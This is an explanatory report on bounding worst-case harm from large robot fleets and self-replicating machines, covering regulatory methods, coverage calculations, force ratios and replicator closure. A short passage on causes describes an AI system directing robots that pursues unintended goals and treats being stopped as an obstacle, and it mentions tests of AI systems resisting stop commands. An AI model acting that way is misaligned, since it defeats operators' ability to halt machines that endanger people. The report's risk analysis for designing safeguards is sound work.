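# Worst-case physical harm from large robot populations and self-replicating machines

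## What a worst-case estimate is and which machines it concerns

Autonomous robots sense their surroundings and act on them without a person steering each movement. Each can injure people near it, as a car or a factory press can. This report covers how much physical harm such machines could do if there were very many of them, or if they could build more of themselves, and what the people who design, own and regulate them need to do about that possibility. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so estimates of its possible size rely on a method from the chemical and nuclear industries, where engineers have to plan for accidents worse than any they have had.

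### Worst-case estimates in safety engineering

A worst-case estimate, or bounding estimate, is an upper limit on harm under stated assumptions, with no probability attached. IUPAC, the international chemistry union, defines an "upper boundary" as an estimate of the plausible upper limit to a quantity's true value, and adds that this is usually not a statistical confidence limit. *Consequence Analysis*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), likewise describes the study of an incident's effects as "independent of frequency or probability".

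US chemical regulation, for example, requires companies that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to calculate how far a worst-case release could seriously injure people. *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999), guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), sets the assumptions. Analysts must assume the loss of the largest quantity that a single vessel or pipe could release. They may count dikes and walls as protection because these work passively, but not automatic valves or sprays. The expected frequency of the event is "not an allowable consideration", and the company need not find a cause for the vessel's failure. For the same release of 20,000 pounds of sulphur dioxide over ten minutes, EPA's formula gives a danger distance of about 11 miles assuming open country and 4.5 miles assuming a built-up area.

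EPA acknowledges that a company may be able to imagine a release larger than the contents of one vessel, but does not require the company to model it. EPA's "worst case" is therefore the worst within a boundary set by the regulator. An estimate for robots also needs a boundary, such as one machine, one company's machines or every machine in a country, and the choice can change the result a thousandfold. The largest quantity does not always cause the most harm. EPA's *Worst-case release from smaller process with larger distance to endpoint* explains that a smaller quantity of a substance can be the worst case if it is hotter, under higher pressure or closer to the site's edge. Similarly, a few hundred robots in a crowded railway station might do more harm than many thousands in closed warehouses.

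The US Department of Energy (DOE) applies a similar method to nuclear facilities other than reactors. Under DOE's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014), analysts start from an "unmitigated" accident, in which filters and fire suppression fail and no operator steps in. They may exclude a process failure that physical law makes impossible, provided the argument does not depend on the facility's own safety features. They may also assume that a limit on the facility's inventory holds if a safety-grade control protects it. These rules carry over fairly well to robots. A worst-case estimate can rely on limits such as battery capacity and top speed, but not on an emergency-stop button. It can rely on a cap on the number of machines only if someone enforces it.

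The purpose of the estimate is to decide which safeguards a facility needs. DOE compares the estimated radiation dose to a person at the site boundary with 25 rem, a level that DOE (2026) calls a "bright line" in its answers to frequent questions about the standard. If the unmitigated dose would clearly be far above 25 rem, the analyst need not calculate it exactly, because the facility is already known to need safety controls.

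A forecast differs from a worst-case estimate because it must state how likely each outcome is. The "reasonable worst-case scenario" used in British emergency planning falls between the two. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes it as the worst plausible version of a risk once planners exclude highly unlikely extremes. Officials then score its likelihood separately, over five years for accidents and natural events and over two years for malicious acts. For a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population falls ill and put the chance at 5–25%. Even so, the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) warns that such scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

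Bounding estimates can be too conservative. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), the Safety Case Forum's guide for the British nuclear industry, reports that over-conservatism is relatively common and makes safety cases larger, more complex and more expensive. US chemical rules, as reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Risk Management Program* (2022), partly address this by requiring companies to model a second scenario that is more likely than the worst case. Over-conservatism is harder to correct for robots because there is no long accident record to check estimates against. An analyst who multiplies several extreme assumptions together can reach a total too large to help anyone choose a safeguard.

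### The harm relation

A simple product organises the whole problem:

harm = number of machines × share that goes wrong together × harm per machine per hour × hours until they are stopped

DOE's standard provides a close precedent. Under it, analysts calculate a radioactive release by multiplying five factors: the amount of material present, the fraction that the accident affects, the fraction that becomes airborne, the fraction that people can inhale and the fraction that escapes the building. They set the fraction affected to 1.0 unless they can justify another value. The equivalent for robots is to assume that every machine goes wrong unless someone can show why some would not.

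An invented city of 2 million people has 20,000 delivery robots. Its force ratio, the number of police, soldiers or robots per 1,000 inhabitants, is therefore 10. Half of the robots belong to one fleet, a group that shares a maker, software or command channel and can therefore fail or be misused together. A faulty update causes each robot in this fleet to inflict one serious injury per 500 hours of operation. The company halts them after three hours, by which time they have caused 20,000 × 0.5 × 0.002 × 3 = 60 serious injuries.

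For a bounding estimate, the analyst drops the favorable assumptions and supposes that all 20,000 robots go wrong, nobody intervenes, and the robots run until their batteries are flat after ten hours. The total is then 20,000 × 1 × 0.002 × 10, or 400. If the robots can recharge themselves, the analyst has to find some other limit on the time. Neither figure measures how often such an event would happen. In DOE's terms, the robots are a hazard, which means a source of danger regardless of likelihood. A statement of risk would also have to include the likelihood.

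The share of machines that fail together depends on common-cause failure, in which one fault, update, outage or intrusion makes many machines fail at once. Harm per machine depends on the robot's reach and on how well its protective functions work. Reach is the distance within which one robot can sense or act on something in the time allowed. Engineers express how well protective functions work as a dangerous failure rate, which is how often per hour of operation a safety function fails in a way that leaves people unprotected.

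The relation is also crude because it treats harm as proportional to the number of robots. This is often too pessimistic, since people flee, robots get in each other's way, and two robots attacking the same person do not cause twice the injury. In EPA's formula for sulphur dioxide in open country, doubling the release lengthens the danger distance by only about 47%. The relation can also be too optimistic, for example when robots disable a hospital or a water supply and people are later injured by other causes.

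### Factory-made robots and machines that make machines

In the delivery example, if the machines go wrong, their number grows only when factories ship more. The possible harm therefore depends on the robot population, or stock, meaning all the robots in use at one time in a given place or in the world. Stock is different from yearly production. A country that makes a million robots a year, each lasting five years, will end up with a stock of about five million.

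A replicator is a machine, or a set of machines, that can make a working copy of itself. Because the number of replicators depends on time, the harm they do is not simply proportional to time. Suppose 100 replicators have a doubling time (the time a population or an industry takes to double) of 30 days, and that nothing they need runs short. After 300 days there are 102,400 of them, and together they have worked for about 4.4 million machine-days, compared with 30,000 for a fixed population of 100. Stopping a month late would add a tenth to the harm from the fixed population but double the harm from the replicators.

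"Nothing runs short" is a large assumption. How far it holds depends on closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a replicating system can supply for itself. A component that the system needs but cannot make is called a vitamin part, and whoever controls the supply of vitamin parts controls the system's growth. Designers can also use broadcast control, in which the machines don't store their full instructions and stop when an outside signal stops. The most extreme scenario, without any of these limits, is ecophagy (popularly "grey goo"), in which replicators consume living matter and turn it into copies of themselves.

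The two cases, large robot populations and self-replicating machines, overlap. A robot factory staffed by robots is a replicator in a loose sense if its suppliers, mines and power stations also run without people.

### Four ways harm could start

Worst-case analysts can ignore causes when they calculate total harm, but they need to consider them when they choose safeguards. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts AI catastrophes partly by who or what is responsible: human error, human malice, an AI system with its own goals, or several mixtures of these. The scheme also covers computer viruses that take over hardware. Four starting points are enough for robots.

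- **Accident.** A design fault, a bad update or a mistaken command sends machines wrong. The operators want them to stop and will help to stop them.
- **Hijacking.** An intruder takes over machines that belong to someone else. The operators still want them to stop, but they may have lost the means.
- **Deliberate use.** A state or a group turns its own robots on people. Those who hold the off switch are now the ones who do not want to use it.
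- **An AI system acting against its operators' wishes.** The system that directs the robots pursues something its operators did not intend, and it may treat being stopped as an obstacle.

The time until the machines stop becomes harder to bound further down this list, because fewer of the people and systems in control are cooperating. Nuclear practice offers little help with the last three starting points. DOE's test of whether a chain of human errors is plausible considers motives "short of intent to cause harm", so it excludes sabotage. Turchin and Denkenberger also list arms races and companies that knowingly take risks for profit. Those conditions make all four starting points more likely, but an accident or an attack would still have to start the machines.

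They observe that the danger from a virus depends on the number of hardware systems and their power, which are two of the factors in the harm relation. They think an attack on billions of sophisticated, largely autonomous robots might cause human extinction, but they give no calculation for this. They also judge that a virus confined to a single kind of target would not cause extinction.

### History of the worry

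Fear of self-replicating machines predates robots. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) traces ideas of self-reproducing, evolving machines to nineteenth-century writers, including Samuel Butler and George Eliot. The mathematician John von Neumann later supplied the theory. He spoke on automata at a symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948 and, according to History of Information's *John von Neumann Compares the Functions of Genes to Self-Reproducing Automata*, likened them to genes. In his scheme, as described in the university notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a replicator contains a constructor, a copier, a controller and a written description of all three. The copier duplicates the description, the constructor builds a new machine from one copy, and the new machine receives another copy so that it can reproduce too. Von Neumann also saw that such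 a machine could make other things besides itself, as Taylor and Dorin note in *From Idea to Reality*.

The physicist Freeman Dyson described the consequences in *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, a lecture he gave in London on 16 May 1972. He imagined a single "egg machine" that would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities or raise chickens. He said it would end poverty if used wisely, but that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Dyson assumed that the programs would always remain under human control, so bad human decisions could cause this disaster without any machine rebellion. He suggested strict limits on such machines on Earth and thought they belonged on the Moon, Mars and the asteroids.

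Participants in a 1980 NASA study of a lunar factory that would enlarge itself worried about control. Taylor and Dorin recount in *More Recent Developments* that the participants thought a machine able to reproduce in unstructured surroundings would probably also have to reprogram itself to some degree, and so might change in ways nobody had planned.

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler extended the problem to molecular machines in his book *Engines of Creation*. It described tiny assemblers that could build almost anything, and the "grey goo" that might follow if some of them copied themselves without limit. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle credit the book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators. In 2000 Robert Freitas calculated how fast physical limits would let such replicators spread. That year Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems,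 brought the subject to a wide audience in an essay for *Wired* magazine. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology shared a danger that earlier weapons lacked, the power to self-replicate, and that scientists should give up some lines of research.

Freitas and Merkle were calmer, pointing out that people have lived with replicators, from horses to bacteria, for thousands of years and have managed the risks. This is a fair argument against panic, though that history includes plagues and invasive species. Official interest remained low. In 2003 the US House of Representatives voted for a review that would have covered self-replicating nanoscale machines, but the final law limited the review to whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

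Attention has since moved to machines that people can already make. In 2017 a short film about small killer drones reached a worldwide audience, and later wars have provided real cases to debate. Since 2025 much of the discussion has concerned humanoid robots and possible factories run by AI systems with few workers. Drexler and Joy worried about machines that multiply by copying themselves, but an ordinary assembly line can also produce millions of machines, and one software update can reach them all.

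### The evidence and its limits

Because the event has not happened, each kind of evidence bears on only one or two factors of the harm relation, and the others have to be assumed. Production figures help establish how many machines exist today, but sales counts do not show how many still work or who could command them. Growth models project the number into the future, and their results depend heavily on the doubling time the modeller chooses. Geometry and physics can show how much ground a given number of robots could cover, or how fast replicators could grow with a given supply of energy, but these calculations are only as reliable as their inputs. Laboratory replicators prove that machines can copy themselves in some sense, although those that Taylor and Dorin had surveyed by 2020 were slow and needed specialised surroundings.

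Records of accidents, outages and intrusions come closest to measuring what share of machines fails together and how long it takes to stop them, but these records come from fleets whose owners were trying to help. War records cover deliberate use against armed opponents, so they provide little evidence about attacks on people who have no defences. Tests of AI systems that control robots can show whether a system will carry out a harmful order or resist a stop command, but only in situations designed for the test. Most published estimates of mass harm multiply several factors, as in the delivery-robot example, so an error in a guessed factor carries through to the result. That factor is often the share of machines that fails together, which nobody can observe at full scale until a large fleet fails within reach of people.

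## Calculating how many robots it takes to cover an area

Whether 20,000 robots are enough to cover an area depends on what "cover" means. It can mean that a robot stands near every point, that a robot passes every point at regular intervals, or that there are enough robots for the people who live there. Each meaning has its own formula, and the results for a single city range from a few hundred robots to tens of thousands. Suppose the invented city of 2 million people, with its 20,000 delivery robots, lies on 1,000 square kilometres of flat, open ground.

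### A robot near every point

Under standing cover, every point in the city lies within reach, r, of at least one robot. One robot then serves a circle with an area of πr². Circles leave gaps unless they overlap, so dividing the city's area by πr² gives too few robots. The most economical layout is a honeycomb. Each robot stands at the centre of a regular hexagon whose corners are exactly r away, and the hexagons fit together without gaps. A hexagon of this size has an area of about 2.6r², so the number of robots N for an area A is

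N = 2A / (3√3 × r²)

The mathematician Richard Kershner proved in 1939 that no layout needs fewer circles than a hexagonal one when the circles are small compared with the area. According to Fejes Tóth's *Some packing and covering theorems*, the circles' combined area must be at least 1.209 times the area they cover. Because of this overlap, covering an area takes at least about 21% more robots than dividing it by the area one robot covers would suggest.

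For the city, the formula gives 385 robots at a reach of 1 km and about 38,500 at 100 m. For the world's 149 million square kilometres of land, it gives about 57 million at 1 km and 5.7 billion at 100 m. Because r is squared, cutting the reach to a tenth multiplies the number of robots by a hundred.

The city's edge matters much less. *Obstacle Constrained Total Area Coverage in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Shyam and Kumar, 2010) gives Kershner's upper limit on the number of circles needed to cover a finite area, which allows for circles that spill over the boundary. For a square city, the limit is 488 robots at a radius of 1 km, 27% more than the formula gives, but at 100 m it is less than 3% more.

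A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, travels 100 m in just over a minute and 1 km in about 11 minutes. The 385 robots could therefore reach any point in the city in about 11 minutes, and the 38,500 in just over a minute. This assumes they can travel in straight lines. On a fine rectangular grid of streets, the points within a travel distance r form a diamond with an area of 2r², so reaching every point in just over a minute would take 50,000 robots.

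A planner can put a second robot within reach of every point, in case the first one fails, with 73% more robots than single cover needs. *Two-Fold Circle-Covering of the Plane under Congruent Voronoi Polygon Conditions* (Chen, 2014) cites a 1960 layout that does this with a density of 2.094. For the city, with a reach of 100 m, that is about 66,700 robots in total.

### A robot passing at intervals

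Far fewer robots can cover the same area if they move and a gap between visits is acceptable. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* defines search effort as sweep width times speed times time, and coverage as effort divided by the area searched. For an ideal sensor, which detects everything within its range and nothing beyond, the sweep width is twice the range. A real sensor misses some nearby objects and detects some distant ones, so its sweep width is defined as that of an ideal sensor that would find the same number of objects per hour.

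If each point needs one visit in every interval T, coverage per interval has to equal 1, and

N = A / (w × v × T × u)

where w is the sweep width, v the speed and u the share of time that a robot spends on patrol instead of charging. With a sweep width of 50 m and a speed of 1.5 m/s, one robot sweeps 0.27 square kilometres in an hour. Hourly visits to the whole city would take about 3,700 robots that never stopped, or 7,400 if they spent half their time charging. Standing cover with the same 25 m reach would take 616,000, even with no allowance for charging.

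Patrolling reduces the number of robots needed by less when visits are more frequent. Visits every minute would take 444,000 robots. Covering all the world's land would take 1.1 billion robots for hourly visits and about 46 million for daily visits.

Researchers on robot patrol call the time between successive visits to a point its idleness, and they usually try to reduce either the average or the worst value (*Practical Handling of Dynamic Environments in Decentralised Multi-Robot Patrol*, 2025). The formula gives the same idleness everywhere, which real routes rarely achieve. *ε-Optimal Multi-Agent Patrol using Recurrent Strategy* (2025) simulated five to ten robots on the layouts of six real campuses. On one campus with five robots, average idleness was 949 time units when each robot always headed for the neighbouring point that had gone longest without a visit, and 1,061 under a simpler,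 repeating schedule. A 12% difference is small compared with the effect of choosing a different sweep width or interval.

### Robots without a common plan

The patrol formula applies only when lanes never overlap. The US Navy faced the problem of searching without such lanes during World War II, when it wanted to use its planes and ships efficiently against submarines. Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, dates the first technical report to May 1942. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician, later published the theory in a series of articles that ended with *The Theory of Search* (1957).

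Koopman's formula for random search takes a few steps to derive. Cut a searcher's path, of total length L, into n short pieces and scatter them independently over the area. Each piece has a chance of wL/(nA) of passing close enough to a motionless target. The chance that every piece misses is (1 − wL/(nA)) multiplied by itself n times, which approaches e^(−C) as n grows, where C is the coverage, wL/A. The chance of finding the target is therefore

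P = 1 − e^(−C)

Robots searching at random find 63% of targets by the time they have swept a total area equal to the search area, 86% at twice that area and 95% at three times. Robots with ideal sensors moving in perfect parallel lanes would find every target in a single sweep. Each extra random searcher adds less than the one before because more of its path crosses ground that others have already searched. To pass 99% of the city's points within an hour, uncoordinated robots would need to sweep a total of 4.6 times the city's area, which would take about 34,000 machines instead of the 7,400 needed for one sweep in perfect lanes.

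Organised searches usually fall between the two results. The U.S. Coast Guard treats the random curve as a lower limit on what an organised search should achieve, and also as a possibly realistic estimate when navigation errors and moving targets disrupt the planned search.

The same reasoning applies to robots that stand still in random places. The chance that a given point has no robot within reach is e^(−Nπr²/A), so 38,500 randomly placed robots with a reach of 100 m would cover only 70% of the city. Covering 99% would take about 147,000.

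For a worst-case estimate, the important result is that a fleet the size of the city's 20,000 delivery robots can come close to most of the city without a coordinated plan, as long as the ground is open to it. If the robots were parked at random, 47% of the city would lie within 100 m of one. If they moved about at random for an hour, with half of them charging at any time, their coverage would be 2.7 and they would pass within 25 m of 93% of the city's points.

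### Robots per inhabitant

Military planners estimate the force needed to keep order from the number of inhabitants rather than the area in square kilometres. The standard reference, *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995), compares force ratios across past operations. Quinlivan, who worked at the US research organisation RAND, argued that the size of the force has little to do with the number of guerrillas, because most of the force protects and controls the population.

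The United States had about 2.3 sworn police officers per 1,000 people. The American constabulary in occupied Germany had 2.2. India's campaign in Punjab had 5.7, and the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965 had 6.6. British forces reached about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya in 1952 and again in Northern Ireland.

Quinlivan called these cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and wrote that sufficient numbers are necessary for success but do not guarantee it. His article does not set 20 per 1,000 as a rule, but others turned it into one. The US military monograph *Counterinsurgency Force Ratios* traces American planning models to Quinlivan's work, and the 2006 field manual of the US Army and Marine Corps gave 20 per 1,000 as a minimum. At that ratio, it would take 40,000 robots to cover the city and about 165 million to cover the world. At the ordinary American police ratio,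 it would take 4,600 and 19 million.

Later statistical work supports only a loose link between troop density and outcomes. Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010) studied 41 large counterinsurgency campaigns for the US Department of Defense in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*. Their fitted curve gives the government side a 50% chance of success at 16 troops per 1,000 residents and a 75% chance at 40. A logistic curve through those two points gives about 55% at the rule's 20 per 1,000. The government still lost three campaigns in which it had more than 50 per 1,000.

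Even this result depends on how Kneece and colleagues defined population and success. They counted only the population of the area where the fighting took place, and they scored a campaign as a success if the government side avoided military defeat. They cite these choices as reasons their findings differ from those of other research organisations, most of which used the whole country's population.

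The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) also attributes much of the disagreement to definitions. It says estimates of insurgent numbers could be off by perhaps 50% either way, but reports that random changes of that size leave the results much the same. *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (Woodford, 2016) concludes that recent studies generally agree on a positive relationship but have not settled the debate. The monograph on force ratios tested the theory on the French war in Algeria and the Kenyan Emergency, and found gaps that it traced to political decisions.

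Force ratios count everyone in the security forces, including those asleep or on leave, so the number needed changes when robots replace people. A police officer with a 40-hour week is on duty 24% of the time, while a robot that spends half its time charging is on duty 50% of the time. About 9.5 robots per 1,000 inhabitants would therefore provide the same presence as 20 officers per 1,000. But officers also question witnesses, calm disputes and win or lose the cooperation of the people around them, and force ratios don't measure how well a robot would do any of this.

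The other problem is that controlling people is different from harming them. The historical forces were trying to make daily life orderly for months or years, but a malfunctioning robot can injure someone without controlling anybody. The ratio of 20 per 1,000 is therefore some guide to the size of an occupying force, but it doesn't set a minimum number of robots for mass injury.

### What open ground leaves out

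Most real conditions raise the number of robots needed on land. Sweep width is smaller in rough, heavily forested terrain than in smooth terrain with little vegetation, and if it halves, a patrol needs twice as many robots. Shyam and Kumar consider lakes and swamps that a sensor can see across but cannot be placed in. If the centre of a hexagon is under water and its land is scattered islands, the hexagon may need up to five sensors instead of one. Hills, trees and walls are worse because they also block the sensors' view.

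In a city, buildings have the largest effect on the number of robots needed. Suppose the 2 million inhabitants live in 800,000 homes with four rooms each, and the doors are closed. Keeping every point in those homes in sight of a robot would take at least 3.2 million robots, one per room, which is more than 80 times the figure for open ground at 100 m. Offices, shops and stairwells would add to that. Fewer robots could patrol the rooms in turn if they could open doors and climb stairs, but each room would go much longer between visits. Robots that cannot do so stay outside, however many there are. A worst-case analyst could count walls and locked doors as passive protection, like the dikes in EPA's rules, unless the robots can open or break them.

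Charging and repairs reduce the number of robots working at any one time, so the fleet must be larger. If standing robots also spend half their time away from their posts charging, the number needed rises from 38,500 to 77,000. If a tenth of a patrol fleet is always under repair, the number rises from 7,400 to 8,200. Repair hardly matters in an event that lasts three hours, as in the example of the faulty update, but it matters more as time passes. In a fleet that loses 2% of its working machines each day and repairs none, half have failed after about 34 days.

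Robots also need to communicate to divide the ground between them. In the honeycomb layout, neighbours stand √3 × r apart, which is 173 m at a reach of 100 m, and a signal may have to pass through several buildings. *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026) simulated patrols with limited radio links. The robots passed on records of where others had been, and so avoided repeating visits as their number grew. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Exploration with Probabilistic Peer Intent and Multi-hop Plan Propagation* (2026) simulated robots that could communicate only within 15 m and in line of sight. One of its main measures was how much of the explored ground two or more robots had mapped. As this overlap grows, performance falls from the result for parallel lanes toward Koopman's result for random search.

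People also react by leaving, hiding, shutting doors and disabling machines, whereas the random-search formula is derived for a stationary target. Morse wrote in 1974 that the theory of searching for an active evader was only beginning. Research on robot patrol still often treats an opponent as a separate, "adversarial" problem, which *Practical Handling of Dynamic Environments in Decentralised Multi-Robot Patrol* does not address.

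People cluster, which reduces the number of robots needed and can outweigh several of these difficulties. Morse recommends sending each new unit of search effort where the expected return is greatest. If 90% of the world's people lived on 10% of its land, standing cover at 100 m for those people would take about 570 million robots, compared with 5.7 billion for all land. But crowded places can be hard to enter. Quinlivan describes dense squatter settlements without planned roads as extremely difficult to patrol or control.

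### Tests with real robots

Researchers have tested physical robots on coverage tasks only in small numbers and over small areas. In *Multi-CAP* (2025), three wheeled robots with laser scanners covered two unfamiliar sites, each 60 by 24 metres. Each robot's share of a site was 480 square metres, compared with 135,000 square metres in the hourly patrol of the invented city.

Other tests were of similar size. In *Energy-Efficient Multi-Robot Coverage Path Planning of Non-Convex Regions of Interests* (2026), two small drones flew 615 metres of planned path around a no-fly zone in 78 seconds, with wind pushing them slightly off course. In *Density-Driven Area Coverage for Nonholonomic Multi-Robot Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2026), five robots, each 11 centimetres across, took 307 seconds to finish a coverage task in a 3.2 by 2 metre arena.

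The trials for *Obstacle-Aware Autonomous Coverage and Navigation for Outdoor Robots* (2026) came closer to everyday conditions. They took place on five outdoor areas, included docking and recovery from faults, and sometimes had pedestrians in the way. The largest site, at 1.5 hectares, was only simulated. In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025), a real drone swarm flew outdoors inside a circle 50 metres wide, but the experiment studied how the drones move together rather than how they cover ground.

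Larger numbers appear mainly in simulation. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) simulated 8 to 48 robots and then used 8 real ones, which had to cope with changing light, uneven friction, sensor noise, delayed messages and imprecise motors. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) describes tests with many physical robots as often prohibitively expensive and logistically complex. In its simulated corridor, doubling the swarm to eight robots increased the area explored only modestly, consistent with diminishing returns.

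These experiments do not show whether thousands of robots could divide up an unfamiliar city among themselves, and they are weak evidence that a large fleet could not cover a city. The test robots had to plan routes that avoided overlap, often with limited communication or without a map, while a commercial delivery fleet would already have maps, charging points and a central dispatcher. Even without coordination, such a fleet would pass most of the city's open ground within an hour, according to the random-search calculation.

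### Choosing the figure

The figures for open ground measure different things, so a claim that some number of robots could "cover the world" means little unless its author says which figure applies.

| Question | City of 1,000 km² and 2 million people | World |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a robot within 1 km of every point? | 385 | 57 million |
| Is there a robot within 100 m of every point? | 38,500 | 5.7 billion |
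| Does a robot pass within 25 m of every point each hour, with half the time spent charging? | 7,400 | 1.1 billion |
| Are there 20 robots per 1,000 inhabitants? | 40,000 | 165 million |

Standing cover, with r set by speed and time, is the right formula for estimating how quickly robots could reach a person anywhere in the city. The patrol and random-search formulas fit better for a fault that lasts several hours while the robots keep moving. The force ratio applies when a state or group tries to rule a population with machines, and estimates based on it need a wide margin of error.

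A fleet smaller than any of these numbers can still be dangerous, because coverage grows with each robot, starting with the first. If the inhabitants were evenly spread, half of the 38,500 robots would still have about a million people within 100 m. The harm relation is most reasonable for fleets well below full cover. For larger fleets, it tends to overstate the harm because more of the added robots reach people whom other robots can already reach.

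## What self-replication requires and what has been built

The coverage calculations take the number of robots as given. If machines can copy themselves, a handful may be enough to start with, and the danger depends on how fast they multiply and what stops them. Engineers have built several small machines that copy themselves, but nearly all assemble their copies from finished parts that people supply.

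### Von Neumann's scheme

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which includes his 1949 lectures, von Neumann considered why living things can produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations more complicated ones, while machines seem able to build only simpler machines. A machine tool, for example, is more complicated than anything it makes. His answer was a design on paper for a machine that floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts, such as girders, switches, muscles and welding tools. The machine has a constructor, a copier and a controller. The constructor can build any machine for which it has a description, not only a copy of itself.

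If φ(X) stands for the description of a machine X, the whole replicator is A + B + C together with φ(A + B + C). One cycle of copying runs as follows:

1. C starts B, which turns the description into three copies.
2. C starts A, which uses up one copy to build a second A + B + C.
3. C attaches another copy to the new machine and releases it. The parent keeps the last one.

In the lecture itself, B makes only two copies. The book's editor, Arthur Burks, points out that the parent then ends the cycle without a description. The parent can never reproduce again, so the number of machines able to reproduce stays at one. If B makes three copies, that number doubles every cycle.

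The machine has to both follow the description and copy it. If it only followed the description, it would build a machine with no description, which could build nothing. Including a description of the description does not help, because that would need its own description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's copier avoids this problem by duplicating the description without interpreting it. Freitas and Merkle note that biologists later found the same two uses in living cells, where ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions and separate enzymes copy the DNA.

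In the 1970s Richard Laing worked out schemes in which one machine inspects another and builds a duplicate from what it finds, without needing a written description. Withholding the blueprints would not be enough to stop a machine that could do this.

Von Neumann's machine needs only a longer description to make any other product, D, as well. If the description covers A + B + C + D, the machine makes a D each time it copies itself. A random error in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the next generation unable to reproduce, but an error in the description of D passes to all later generations, as would a deliberate change. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, compare this with a virus, which has no machinery of its own and makes an infected cell produce more viruses. Similarly, an intruder who could replace the description in someone else's replicators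 would not need to build their own.

Von Neumann's scheme proves that self-copying involves no contradiction, but it omits most of the engineering. His first design ignored fuel and assumed that the parts already existed. He admitted that this left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half. He also guessed that a machine would need millions of simple parts before it could build others as complicated as itself, though he had no good estimate.

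How much a demonstration of self-replication proves depends on the parts the robot starts with. In an example from Freitas and Gilbreath, a robot "copies" itself by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

### One machine or many specialists

Von Neumann's replicator is a single machine that performs every task itself. In what Freitas and Merkle call the factory model, each machine is a specialist that cannot copy itself, but together the machines can make every part of every machine in the factory. The factory can then grow or build a second factory.

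Human industry, including its workers, already replicates itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) observe that the world's machines together make all the world's machines. They add that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

The two types require different methods to stop. A factory that depends on one furnace stops copying itself when the furnace stops, and it is too large to hide. With single-machine replicators, every survivor can restart the population, so stopping 99% of them sets the population back by less than seven doubling times.

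### Closure

Freitas and Zachary point out that even a system with full closure is not isolated, because it still takes in sunlight and ore. A system can also lack closure in only one respect. For example, a lunar factory that people on Earth steer by radio has only partial closure of information, and it stops copying itself when the link fails.

Parts are often the hardest requirement, because each machine added to make them has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of parts and cannot make some of them. Its designers add machines to make the missing ones, and those machines contain new kinds of parts. If each kind of part requires on average half a new kind, the total is 1,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 2,000. At 0.9 new kinds per part the total is 10,000, and at 1 or more it grows without limit. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later study of lunar replicators,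 counts a system as fully closed only if it makes all its components and all the tools for making them.

To copy itself, a factory has to make every kind of part it needs, and make them all quickly enough. If a copy needs 1,000 bearings and the factory makes one a day, the copy takes almost three years.

For raw materials, Freitas and Zachary calculate an extraction ratio, the mass of soil that a factory must process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of machinery:

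extraction ratio = share of the element in the machinery ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

If an element makes up 5% of the machinery and 1% of the soil, and the factory recovers half of it from the soil, the factory must process 0.05 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = 10 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery. A factory that processes only 5 kg gets half of the element it needs, so its closure of materials is 97.5% even if it has plenty of everything else. Designers can raise closure by avoiding rare elements, which is often easier than digging more soil.

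### Why vitamin parts set the rate of growth

According to Freitas and Zachary, early studies of space manufacturing estimated that 90–96% closure was attainable for particular uses that did not involve replication. The remaining 4–10% were vitamin parts such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

A hypothetical 100-ton system makes 95% of its own mass and can build a copy in a year. Each copy needs 5 tons of chips and bearings from outside, so suppliers that deliver 50 tons a year can support ten new copies a year. Starting from one system, the number can double each year until it reaches sixteen, because these doublings need at most 40 tons a year. The next doubling would need 80 tons, so from then on the number rises by ten a year, however many systems could build copies.

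| Year | No vitamin parts needed | 95% closure, 50 tons a year | 99% closure, 50 tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 36 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 56 | 164 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 76 | 264 |

Raising closure to 99% makes the later growth five times faster, but the number of copies added each year is still fixed. The population keeps doubling only if closure is complete or the supply grows along with the number of systems.

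The table also leaves out wear. If chips and bearings last ten years, each 95% system needs half a ton of replacements a year. One hundred systems would use all 50 tons and leave nothing for copies, so the population could not grow past 100. If deliveries stopped, the population would shrink as parts wore out.

A stockpile weakens this control. With 500 tons of vitamin parts in a warehouse, the 95% system could make 100 more copies of itself after the last delivery, so a worst-case estimate must include stocks as well as deliveries. The share of its mass that a system makes itself can also be a misleading measure of how much it depends on suppliers. Chips weigh very little, so a system could make 99.9% of its mass and still depend entirely on one chip factory. Another system might need a large mass of bearings but be able to buy them from any of hundreds of dealers. The control is strongest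 for parts with few makers who know what their customers are building.

### NASA's lunar factory

NASA's 1980 study, a summer programme at the University of Santa Clara, is the best-known attempt to design a full replicator. The participants wanted to avoid sending workers from Earth whenever a lunar factory needed rebuilding. Their design starts with a 100-ton "seed" that unfolds into a disc 120 metres across.

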